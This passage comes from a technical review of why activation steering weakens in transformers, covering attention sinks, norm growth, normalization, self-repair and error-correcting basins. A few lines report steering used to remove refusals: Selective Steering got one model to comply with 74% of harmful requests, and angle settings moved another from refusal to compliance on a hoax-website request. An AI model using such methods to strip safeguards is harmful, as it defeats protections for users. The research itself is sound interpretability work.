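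Suppose the residual stream has length 100 at ordinary tokens and 2,000 at the first token, and the operator adds a perpendicular steering vector v of length 50 everywhere. After normalization, v's share is 0.45 at ordinary tokens and 0.025 at the first. A head that gives 84.5% of its attention to the first token then receives an average share of 0.09, a fifth of what it would receive if every token were ordinary. Such heads therefore pass on little of a steering vector, but they don't explain why its effect levels off, because they also suppress the prompt's content and do so equally at low and high α.

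### Steering or skipping the first token

No published study appears to have measured the attention that sinks receive with and without residual-stream steering, or to have compared steering the first token with skipping it. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) found that a steering vector restored attention to the start of a user's interruption, but it did not report on sinks.

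The closest experiment changes the first token without a steering vector. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first token attend to the whole prompt at one layer, so that it carried information about the prompt instead of being nearly constant. Later layers then gave it less attention and gave more to other tokens in the prompt. The average drop was 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 52 in Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that also takes images. The sink therefore depends on what the first token contains, but much more in some models than in others. The size of the drop did not predict the benefit. Llama's average score on the test questions beat the best competing method's by 3.6 points, and Qwen's did by 1.4.

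A steering vector would usually disturb the first token much less. In the example above, adding a vector of length 50 to a stream of length 2,000 turns the stream by only 1.4 degrees, so the first token's key stays almost the same. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations in Qwen3 8B appear in the seventh of 36 layers and last until the final two. *What Drives Representation Steering?* steered the same model at layer 20, where the sink has already formed. Skipping the first token at such layers should make almost no difference, because normalization removes nearly all of the vector from that token.

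A vector added before the massive activations form could in principle prevent them, since the first token is still of ordinary length, but the sink should still be hard to dislodge. Adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the stream reduces the stream's component along the sensitive direction to 89% after normalization. The MLP squares this component, so the massive activation shrinks to about 80% of its usual size. An activation in the thousands would still dominate the first token. In the models that Sun and colleagues trained, turning off weight decay tripled the largest activation to over 12,000 without making sinks more common, which also suggests that the exact size matters little.

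Even if the first token's key stays the same, steering changes the keys of the other tokens. Luo and colleagues show that when every key shifts by the same amount, the shift cancels out of the attention weights. It no longer cancels if the sink's key stays put, either because the operator skips the first token or because massive activations swamp the vector there. Write v_Q and v_K for the vector as it appears in the queries and keys. In addition to the effect of the steered queries described earlier, and leaving aside the change in the divisor, the scores of the content tokens then change relative to the sink by

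(α q · v_K + α² v_Q · v_K) / √dₕ

The second term has the same sign whether the operator adds or subtracts the vector. Suppose each term equals 1 for positive α. Adding the vector then raises the content scores by 2, which increases the content's share in the example from 15.5% to 57.5%. Subtracting it leaves the share at 15.5%, because the terms cancel. Sinks could therefore make steering work differently in the two directions even when v represents the behaviour perfectly.

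These predictions come from the formulas. An experimenter could check them by running the test proposed for outlier dimensions while recording how much attention each head gives the first token. If the sinks change, the experimenter could then return only the sink's weight to its unsteered value and rescale the others so that the weights still sum to one. *Inherited Heads* suggests the reverse experiment of changing only the sink's score. If strengthening the sinks weakened a steering vector that normally works, and restoring them made one that normally fails work, sinks would be a cause of weak steering.

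## Activation norm across layers

The norm of the residual stream grows as it passes through a transformer, while a steering vector keeps its norm unless later layers respond to it. The vector therefore makes up a shrinking share of each layer's input, which amounts to a fixed rescaling that builds up with depth.

### Why the stream grows

If every layer added an output of the same length, orthogonal to all earlier outputs, the squared lengths would add up. The stream's length would then grow with the square root of the number of layers, so four times as many layers would double it.

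In 2023, researchers found that the norm of the residual stream in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, grew by about 4.5% per layer through most of the model. For the rate to stay constant, the layers' outputs must grow in proportion to the stream. If a layer's output is at right angles to the stream, its norm must be about 30% of the stream's, because √(1 + 0.3²) is about 1.045. The attention weights increased with depth at roughly the rate this requires, so the growth was at least partly built into the weights.

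The researchers favoured the explanation that norm growth helps the model replace old information. A layer reads only a normalized copy of the stream, so it cannot directly measure how large a feature is in the stream itself, which makes the feature hard to delete exactly. If new content is always a little larger, old content makes up a shrinking share of the stream.

A steering vector shrinks relative to the stream in the same way. After 20 layers of 4.5% growth, the stream is 2.41 times as long, so a vector of constant length that started at half the stream's length ends at 21% of it. Everything already in the stream when the operator added the vector shrinks by the same factor, so the vector becomes weaker only relative to what later layers write. The first of those layers read the vector at nearly full strength.

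### Growth in newer models

The growth rate in GPT2-XL does not hold for other models. *The residual growth landscape*, a survey of 43 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, found that the ratio of the stream's length at the last layer to its length at the first ranges from 5 in OLMo-2 to 2,747 in Qwen3-1.7B and does not correlate with model size. If no layer responded to it, a vector added at the first layer would keep a fifth of its relative size in OLMo-2 and less than 0.04% in Qwen3-1.7B. The survey reports a ratio of 510 for GPT2-XL, but 4.5% growth over 48 layers gives about 8, so the two measurements are not comparable.

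Activation norm also grows unevenly within a model. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) reports that the norm of the residual stream in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grows quickly in the early layers, levels off in the middle and grows sharply again near the output. A vector added in the middle of this model would lose little of its size relative to the stream until the last layers.

As the residual stream's norm grows, each layer's output also has less effect on its direction. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that, because layer inputs are normalized, all layers' outputs have about the same norm at the start of training, so later layers turn the stream by a smaller angle. Later layers could learn larger weights to compensate, but most training penalizes large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, the norm of the layers' outputs relative to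 the stream's dropped sharply near the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. Outputs in much of the first half opposed the stream's current direction, while those in the second half reinforced it. These measurements used only ten maths problems.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes these weak layers to pre-norm. (This is not the Sun who studied massive activations.) Under simplifying assumptions, the paper shows that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, very deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged. Removing any single deeper layer from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models usually had little effect on MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, removing deep layers hurt performance most.

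In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in depth. They called a layer useful if replacing it with a linear function raised the loss by more than 10%. The share of useful layers fell from 0.75 in the 12-layer model to 0.53 in the 32-layer model, although a table in the same paper lists all 12 layers of the 12-layer model as useful.

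Similarity between activations in neighbouring layers is weaker evidence than it seems that deep layers do little. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers turn the residual stream by less than 36 degrees, which Sun, Song and colleagues count as high similarity. Yet if all layers had perpendicular outputs of equal size, every layer from the third on would turn the stream by less than that, simply because the stream accumulates earlier outputs. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) make the same point in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, using a measure of similarity across all layers. They found that fifteen of their sixteen models had more similar layers than perpendicular outputs would produce, mainly because the outputs were correlated, but they caution against concluding that models waste their depth.

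### Steering late in a model

A layer that passes on its input unchanged preserves a steering vector but computes nothing from it. Late steering could therefore be weak both because the residual stream has a larger norm by then and because few later layers change their input much.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) stresses the length of the stream. It steers models of 2 and 9 billion parameters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into more interpretable directions. Steering almost stopped working at 92% of the smaller model's depth, where the stream's length was about 188. At 86% of the larger model's depth, 46% of the features never reached the target effect at any strength tested.

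*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) shows that a steering vector's size relative to the activation does not by itself determine how well it works. The paper's trained vectors recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning when added at early and middle layers, but less when added near the output, even though the late vectors shifted the average activation by a larger fraction of its norm.

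### Whether later layers amplify the vector

The 41% figure assumes that later layers neither strengthen nor weaken the vector. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) tested what layers do to small disturbances. It computed the exact derivative of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, then multiplied the derivatives to follow a disturbance to the end of the model.

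The outcome depended heavily on direction. In Llama, about 7 of 4,096 directions dominate at the end, as measured by effective rank. In OLMo, the effective rank fell from 326 before training to 42 after, so training produces much of this concentration.

Effective rank only compares directions with each other, so it would also be low if a few directions grew enormously and all the others kept their length. The share of modes (independent patterns of change) that grew is stronger evidence that typical vectors shrink. In Llama's middle layers, only 17% to 30% of modes grew, while about half would grow if the layers responded to disturbances at random. Norm growth cannot cause this shrinkage, because it leaves the vector at full length, so the layers must be writing output that opposes many small disturbances. These measurements do not show whether steering vectors shrink too, since steering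 vectors come from real activations and may lie mostly in directions that grow.

### Separating direction from length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the stream. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, by Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva, separates these effects in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It uses four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each model and dataset, Aparin and Gaintseva computed a difference of means from 256 pairs of texts and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction v̂. They steered three quarters of the way through the model and measured steering strength by the cosine between the steered stream and v̂.

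| Method | Keeps the stream's length | Gives every token the same cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | No | No |
| Addition, then rescaling to the old length | Yes | No |
| Matched addition, with α set for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a set cosine | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a set angle | Yes | No |
| Rotation to a set cosine, then multiplication by β | No | Yes |

They also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, to test whether direction or length encodes the concepts. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling the activations to length 1 changed the probes' accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. Length may still carry other information, since *The Tell-Tale Norm* reports that activations are longer at critical steps in a model's reasoning.

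The last method in the table shows what length does during steering:

h → β‖h‖(c v̂ + √(1 − c²) w)

Here c is the target cosine and w is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to v̂. Changing β affects only the length. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, measures the damage. The table gives averages over models and datasets.

| | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
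|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity relative to no steering, c = 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| c = 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| c = 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| c = 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |
| Gain in task score (points), c = 0.1 | 2.03 | 1.59 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| c = 0.3 | 6.53 | 6.03 | 6.20 | 6.02 |
| c = 0.5 | 6.65 | 6.72 | 7.10 | 7.33 |
| c = 0.7 | 2.34 | 3.45 | 3.94 | 4.83 |

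At c = 0.7, making the stream 20% longer lowers perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but the model is still badly broken, with perplexity at 83.5 times its normal value. At this strength, steering adds a perpendicular vector about as long as the stream itself, and the task score is already past its peak. Steering at c = 0.3 gives most of the benefit with much less damage, and changing the stream's length there has little effect.

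### Why a longer stream might help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a larger norm gives the residual stream more capacity. At a fixed norm, a strong concept leaves less room for the other information the model needs.

The update rule for pre-norm models suggests a different explanation. Normalization removes β, so the next layer receives the same input and writes the same output F(N(h)) whatever β is. The difference appears when the layer adds that output to the stream:

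βh + F(N(h)) = β(h + F(N(h)) / β)

The next normalization removes the β outside the brackets, and the same is true at every later layer. Apart from the tiny constant ε, making the stream 1.2 times as long has the same effect as keeping its length and dividing everything that later layers write at that position by 1.2.

Perplexity may therefore fall because the later layers add less to the residual stream. Strong steering gives them inputs unlike those in training, so their outputs probably do some harm, and reducing those outputs by 17% would limit the harm. At c = 0.1, where the inputs are closer to normal, the same reduction slightly raises perplexity. A weaker form of the capacity explanation remains possible, because information already in the stream is diluted less when later layers add less. An experimenter could test between the two explanations by keeping β at 1 and replacing the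 later layers' outputs with those from an unsteered run. If the text recovered, that would mean the later layers' outputs were causing the harm.

The equivalence also gives an indirect test of gain control. If later layers were counteracting the steering vector, weakening them should make steering more effective. At c = 0.1, the gain instead fell from 2.03 points to 0.84 as β rose, which suggests that the last quarter of these models helps produce the steering effect at low strength. At c = 0.7, the gain rose with β, but this could be because the text was less damaged. The differences are only a point or two, and β might change the scores even without steering, so the test needs a comparison that varies β without steering.

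Other results in the study are mixed on how much length matters. Plain addition and addition with rescaling differ only in length, and they performed almost identically. Matched addition and rotation to a set cosine also differ only in length, but matched addition did much less damage at high strength.

Rotating activations by a fixed angle did far more damage than adding a steering vector and rescaling, although both preserve the norm of the residual stream. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to how the change in direction varies between tokens. The attention sink may be part of the reason. Addition barely turns the first token's activation, because its norm is very large, but a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other token's and might disrupt the sink. Leaving the first token unsteered would test this.

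### Rotation-based steering

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within a fixed plane that contains the steering direction and a second direction derived from differences between layers. It turns the part of the activation that lies in this plane to a chosen angle and leaves the rest unchanged. It applies the rotation after each normalization layer, so the attention and MLP blocks receive a rotated copy and no vector is added to the residual stream. Neither norm growth nor the normalization divisor can then shrink the change.

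The angle gives finer control than an on/off switch. When Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to create a hoax website, it refused at 20 degrees, only described a fictional site at 100, complied more directly at 200, and proposed a responsible website instead at 300.

Rotation in a fixed plane also limits how closely the activation can align with the steering direction. If the part of the activation in the plane is 30% as long as the whole, no angle can raise the cosine with the steering direction above 0.3. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, perplexity at that cosine was only about 1.7 times normal. This limit could explain much of the method's stability, even if the activation's length plays no special role.

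Dang and Ngo nevertheless found that Angular Steering often damages text in small models, which they attribute to its formula changing the length of activations. But the formula as printed in their paper preserves length, because it replaces the activation's component in the steering plane with another vector of the same length in that plane. The formula still changes the activation at 0 degrees, because it turns every activation to the same angle in the plane.

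Selective Steering instead rotates activations by a set angle, and only in layers where harmful and harmless prompts fall on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. In eight models, perplexity never exceeded the paper's threshold at any angle. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the steered model complied with 74% of harmful requests, compared with 13% under Angular Steering. The two methods differ in both the rotation and the choice of layers, so the improvement does not show that length matters.

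*Steering Geometry* (2026) describes Spherical Steering as rotating an activation directly towards the steering direction, without a fixed plane, when the activation points far enough the other way. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) compares a similar rotation with a matched additive update and finds that rotation protects better against harmful prompts.

The success of these rotation methods is weak evidence for gain control. Keeping the stream's length constant does not protect the context from dilution, because turning a vector towards v̂ shrinks its perpendicular part. Adding a vector and then normalizing has the same effect on the next layer's input. The clearer advantage of rotation is that an angle, unlike a raw α, means the same thing at every layer and token. Some failures of plain addition may therefore have resulted from poor choices of α.

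### Feedback across layers

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the loss of steering across layers as a control problem. A controller, such as a thermostat, measures the gap between the current state and a target and uses the gap to set its correction. Here the gap r(k) is the difference of means at layer k between texts with and without the desired behaviour. In the sequential version, Nguyen and colleagues measure r(k) with steering already active in the earlier layers, so it includes whatever those layers did to the earlier vectors. The vector for layer k is

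u(k) = Kₚ r(k) + Kᵢ (r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

The three constants each set the weight of one term. The proportional term corrects the current gap. The integral term adds up past gaps, so it keeps growing while a gap persists. The derivative term responds to the change in the gap since the previous layer, so it reduces the correction when the gap is closing fast.

Suppose the gap starts at 10, each layer pushes it up by 1, and a proportional controller removes half of it at each layer. The gap falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and eventually settles at 2, where the correction equals the push. Adding an integral term with a weight of 0.1 brings the gap to zero, but only after it overshoots to about −1.6. A derivative term can reduce the overshoot.

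Nguyen and colleagues show that common steering methods amount to proportional control and leave a lasting gap of this kind. They found the gap in both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a 150-layer Llama-style model with random weights. The random-weight model had never learned to correct disturbances, so a lasting gap is not evidence of learned compensation.

The full method reduced toxic output more than proportional control did. The table shows results from ten runs per method.

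| Toxic replies, according to a classifier (%) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 5.80 |
| Proportional, each layer measured without steering | 1.12 | 1.78 |
| Proportional, sequential | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| All three terms, sequential | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Much of the improvement came from measuring the gap while steering was active in earlier layers, so it helps to account for their effect on the vectors. The extra terms helped further, though the margins of error overlap. In tests of Angular Steering on harmful requests, the extra terms raised compliance by about 2 percentage points in most models, or about two of the 104 test prompts.

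These vectors are fixed before use, so the controller does not react to the reply as the model generates it. The integral term can also make the total added vector longer, so a fair comparison would give proportional control the same total length. Even if the advantage remained, it would show only that something reduces the effect across layers, not whether the cause is norm growth, differences between texts, or layers whose outputs oppose the vector.

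### Models that normalize their outputs

Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 also normalize what each attention or MLP part writes, as *Peri-LN* (2025) explains. In Gemma 2 the update becomes

h → h + N₂(F(N₁(h)))

where N₁ and N₂ are separate normalization layers with their own learned weights. N₂ fixes the approximate size of every output. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), the stream's size can then grow at most linearly with depth, whereas it has no such limit in an ordinary pre-norm model. The survey's low growth ratio for OLMo-2 fits this.

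A steering vector fades less when the residual stream grows more slowly. N₂ also limits how much any one layer can counteract the vector. But N₂ adds another shared denominator, so if the vector makes one part of a layer's output much larger, N₂ shrinks the rest. This would be divisive normalization of the layer's response to the vector. No published study appears to have measured it during steering.

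The norm of Gemma's residual stream also varies more between prompts. At the layer that Aparin and Gaintseva steered, the standard deviation of the norm at the last prompt token averaged 53% of the mean in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 6% to 9% in the other models. They attribute the difference to Gemma's normalization layers. In Gahtan and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 12B was the only model whose layers were less similar than they would be with perpendicular outputs, and this was no longer the case when every token was scaled to the same norm.

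A single raw α is therefore a poor choice for Gemma. An α that makes the vector half as long as the average stream makes it 33% as long as a stream one standard deviation above the average and 106% as long as a stream one standard deviation below. An operator could see weak steering on some prompts and incoherent text on others, even if every layer treated the vector the same way.

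## Compensation by later layers and later tokens

Normalization and norm growth weaken a steering vector regardless of what the model has learned, whereas active compensation depends on how later layers or tokens respond to the vector. Most researchers studying compensation within a single forward pass have removed part of a model rather than adding something to it.

### Self-repair after a removal

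In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a player is known for. They replaced one attention layer's output with the same layer's output on a different prompt, which removes the information specific to the original prompt. They then measured the score of the token the intact model had ranked highest.

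A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to that score. If nothing else changed, replacing the layer would lower the score by about this amount, but the score usually fell by less. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally push down the score of the leading token, also pushed it down less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The amount of compensation closely tracked the replaced layer's direct effect, which explained 92% of the variance in compensation at layer 23 of 32.

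The Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Self-repair must therefore have an origin other than dropout, which researchers had suspected was the cause. Ordinary training does not include steering vectors either, so any compensation for steering would also have to be a by-product.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. It varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

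They split the repair into changes in later heads, changes in later MLPs and a change in the final normalization. Much of the MLP part came from neurons that normally erase what a head has written. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron, which reads the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons accounted for much of this effect. On over 40% of the tokens tested in Llama 7B, the most important neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But which neurons mattered most varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

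### Normalization's share of the repair

The normalization part arises because removing a head changes the length of the stream. Let S be the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it. If no other component responds, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Removing a component's output usually shortens the residual stream vector and so lowers the normalization divisor. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

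Even a small fall in S matters. If a token has a score of 10, the head contributes 1 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02, then removing the head's contribution lowers the score to 9.18 instead of 9. Normalization therefore offsets 18% of the direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models, normalization repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because they limited each token's value to between 0% and 100% before averaging. The same average could arise if normalization repaired the whole effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest. Other experiments give smaller shares. Normalization played only a small part in the backup-head experiment by Gong and colleagues described earlier. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that normalization accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation the team checked.

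Adding a vector usually lengthens the residual stream, which raises the normalization divisor and lowers every score, but this is not resistance to steering. Suppose the leading token scores 10, the operator's target token scores 5, and the steering vector adds 1 to the target's score.

| | Leading token | Target token | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Steering, same divisor | 10 | 6 | 4 |
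| Steering, divisor 2% larger | 9.80 | 5.88 | 3.92 |

The larger divisor lowers the target's score from 6 to 5.88, but it lowers the leading token's score by more, so the target ends up slightly more likely than if the divisor had been held fixed. The final normalization works against steering only once the target is already ahead. After a removal, the smaller divisor widens the leading token's lead, which helps preserve the original prediction. Normalization therefore contributes to self-repair but does not counteract steering towards an unlikely token, at least at the final layer.

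### From removal to addition

Whether the rest of self-repair also applies to steering depends on what the later components respond to. McGrath and colleagues distinguish erasure, where a later component cancels part of whatever an earlier one writes, from backup, where a later component acts only when the earlier contribution is missing. The table shows how each would respond to an earlier component that normally contributes 1.

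| Total effect on the score | Component removed | Normal | Component doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Backup that fills in for a missing component | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The backup fully compensates for a removal but does not counteract an addition, whereas erasure weakens the effects of both by the same proportion. In the Chinchilla model, attention layers accounted for more of the response to removals early in the network, but erasure by MLPs accounted for nearly all of it by layer 23. The MLP response is therefore more likely than the attention response to affect steering.

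Ahmad and colleagues tested the difference by varying a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They gave four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families pairs of statements that differed in one attribute, so that one was true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The team set these neurons to a range of doses, where 1 is a neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint between those values. At each dose, they measured how much each later neuron or direction supported the original verdict.

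A backup that switches on when the signal is lost would stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Of the 81 later directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Sixteen of these passed the signal on, and the other 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, opposed it. As the dose fell, one counterweight in Qwen went from lowering the margin for the correct verdict by 5.7 to raising it by 8.7. Lines fitted to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

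At a dose of −1, the core neurons push towards the opposite verdict, and the counterweights push back towards the original one. The components that seem to repair a deletion therefore also oppose an inserted signal. This may also apply to components that look like backups. GPT-2 Small is known for using backup heads when choosing which of two people to name. Of the ten later heads tested on that task, seven followed the same kind of line, and all seven were counterweights.

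The opposition was far from complete, since swapping the core neurons to the opposite value still cut the models' total margin by 53% to 57% with every counterweight active. The responses also stopped growing in proportion to the dose beyond −1, so a strong steering vector would exceed what the counterweights can offset. The count of 52 against 16 does not describe the balance across a whole model, because the team chose directions that promote or suppress words for "true" and "false".

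Counterweights subtract a signal instead of dividing by a total as normalization does, and their effect also depends on direction. A component's slope tended to be steeper the closer its input weights lay to the direction that the core neurons write, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Counterweights could therefore oppose two steering vectors of the same length by very different amounts, whereas normalization treats the two alike if they are at the same angle to the stream.

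In a small experiment, Rushing and Nanda added an attention head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads, then ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less, and the drop grew as they added one, three and five times its output. Other heads contributed more.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers correct the remaining errors in the prediction carried by the residual stream, so a head contributes less when the stream already contains what it would add. If so, steering towards something the model was about to write anyway would be partly offset, because later heads would contribute less of it themselves. Steering towards something unexpected would not have this problem. The idea does not fit every component, as they note that heads which continue repeated text do not seem to undergo self-repair.

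### How long an added vector lasts

*Detecting the Disturbance* tracked the effect of steering vectors across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The steered residual stream turned back towards its unsteered direction, and the difference between the steered and unsteered streams, projected onto the steering vector, shrank from layer to layer. Growth in the stream's norm could explain the first result but not the second, so some components must have added output that opposed the vector. The study covers one model and does not compare random vectors of the same length, so the response may not be specific to steering vectors.

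A fading vector can still have a lasting effect. In the same study, the model had to identify which of ten sentences had received the vector. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time when the researchers added the vector at layer 2, but did no better than chance when they added it at layer 11 or later. In a version with five sentences, every attention head in the layer after the injection shifted its attention most towards the steered sentence. The information had already reached other tokens before the vector faded.

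Of the paper's two explanations for why late injections fail, the more convincing is that they leave too few layers to use the signal. The paper also suggests that fading contributes, but an early vector has more layers in which to fade, so fading cannot explain why early injections work better.

Later layers may also replace the vector with something that has the same effect. The maths vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for Qwen point in very different directions at different layers. Yet adding a vector at any layer from 0 to 26 shifted the final residual stream in a similar direction, with cosines of at least 0.75 between the average shifts. The early vectors would not have had such similar effects if later layers had simply cancelled them.

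*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested for this kind of conversion by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the model had already turned the vector into something else, the effect would survive the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, from blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. This suggests that the vector stays in the residual stream and continues to have an effect through most of the model.

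The test has a weakness if compensation is strong. Suppose later layers have already cancelled 60% of the vector. Subtracting the full vector then leaves −60% of it in the stream, which could hide an effect that had survived. Subtracting only the remaining 40% would avoid this.

*Stories in Space* (2026) added the weights of a linear probe for happiness at a single layer, but behaviour did not change, and later probes no longer detected the shift after a few layers. Steering a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. The paper attributes the loss to self-repair, but each layer has its own probe, so the vector could still be in the residual stream in a direction that later probes do not measure. Steering many layers also adds a larger total vector. Projecting the residual stream at later layers onto the original vector would show whether it was still there.

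*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), by contrast, measured displacements that grew to 1.1 to 3.1 times their initial length. Most still shrank relative to the stream, which grew to 2.5 to 4.7 times its initial length. Random displacements lost about twice as much relative size as structured ones. When the researchers erased one component, later layers rebuilt it to at least 99% of its length, but the stream as a whole never returned to its original path. Later layers can therefore restore something the model needs without undoing all the other changes.

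*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a more complete recovery. The intervention rotated the small part of the stream most closely tied to the next token almost fully away from its original direction. In seven dense models, this part was back within 2 degrees of that direction by the penultimate layer. Recovery was weaker in Mixtral and the larger GPT-OSS model, which send each token through only some of their MLP weights. On a more varied set of prompts, the larger GPT-OSS model was still off by about 30 degrees.

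Norm growth alone could produce such a recovery. If later layers add a vector in the original direction with 50 times the activation's earlier norm, a 90-degree rotation shrinks to about 1 degree. Measuring the length of the displaced part would show whether anything had corrected it.

### Stable regions

Compensation with a ceiling predicts that steering does little until it passes a threshold. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found a similar pattern by moving gradually between two ordinary activations. They recorded the stream after the first layer at the last token of two unrelated prompts, A and B. They then ran prompt A with a mixture of the two in that position:

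(1 − t) × A + t × B

Janiak and colleagues mixed the activations from two prompts, raising the mixing weight t from 0 to 1. The output of the last layer typically barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. They call the flat parts stable regions. They tested 1,000 pairs of prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. In one Qwen model, the jump was less sharp when they mixed the activations after the seventh layer.

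Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size. Untrained models also normalize their activations, so the normalization formula alone cannot create stable regions. Its effect also differs with the size of the change, because division shrinks a large perpendicular vector and barely affects a small one, while a stable region suppresses small changes and lets large ones through.

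Later layers may not respond to a change until it pushes some neurons past their thresholds, so a flat output does not prove that they correct the change. Pairs of prompts with similar meanings, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", also gave nearly straight lines in the smallest Qwen model. A steering vector that changes tone slightly might therefore not push any neurons past their thresholds.

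*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of correction. It compared activations from real text with synthetic ones that had the same mean and covariance, in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Layers usually lengthened the real activations a little but shortened the synthetic ones at many depths. To shorten an activation, a layer must add a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. After more layers, the models treated the synthetic activations much like real ones.

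The response differed enough between real and synthetic activations to tell them apart. At the best layers, ranking activations by their change in length placed a random real activation above a random synthetic one 97% to over 99% of the time. Dividing by length cannot make this distinction, because it does not depend on whether an activation is typical of real text. The correction came mainly from the MLPs, but attention may have further effects, since several of the experiments removed all context except the beginning-of-text token.

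Finlayson and colleagues call a region that attracts activations a basin, and describe steering as moving an activation from one basin to another. Llama 3 8B Instruct has a basin for refusal and another for compliance. Steering a single token position into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. Correction can therefore help steering as well as weaken it, because it reverses a small change but pulls the activation towards the target once the activation has crossed the boundary between basins.

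This suggests choosing α separately for each activation so that the steered activation lands inside the target basin. Steering from English to Chinese this way produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than using a fixed strength. Some weak steering may therefore come from using one α for activations at different distances from the boundary.

The depth at which correction happens is less clear. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B and tracked where they went. Their conference abstract reports that activations were pulled back towards their original position when moved at layers 0 and 7, but not at later layers. In the longer paper, also called *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), recovery was most reliable at layers 7, 15 and 23 and highly variable elsewhere. The two versions agree only on layer 7. Both track activations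 in only a few dimensions, so a disturbance could seem to vanish by moving into the dimensions left out.

### Confidence-regulating neurons

The entropy neurons described earlier control gain by lengthening the stream, which makes the final normalization lower every score. Stolfo and colleagues also investigated what activates them.

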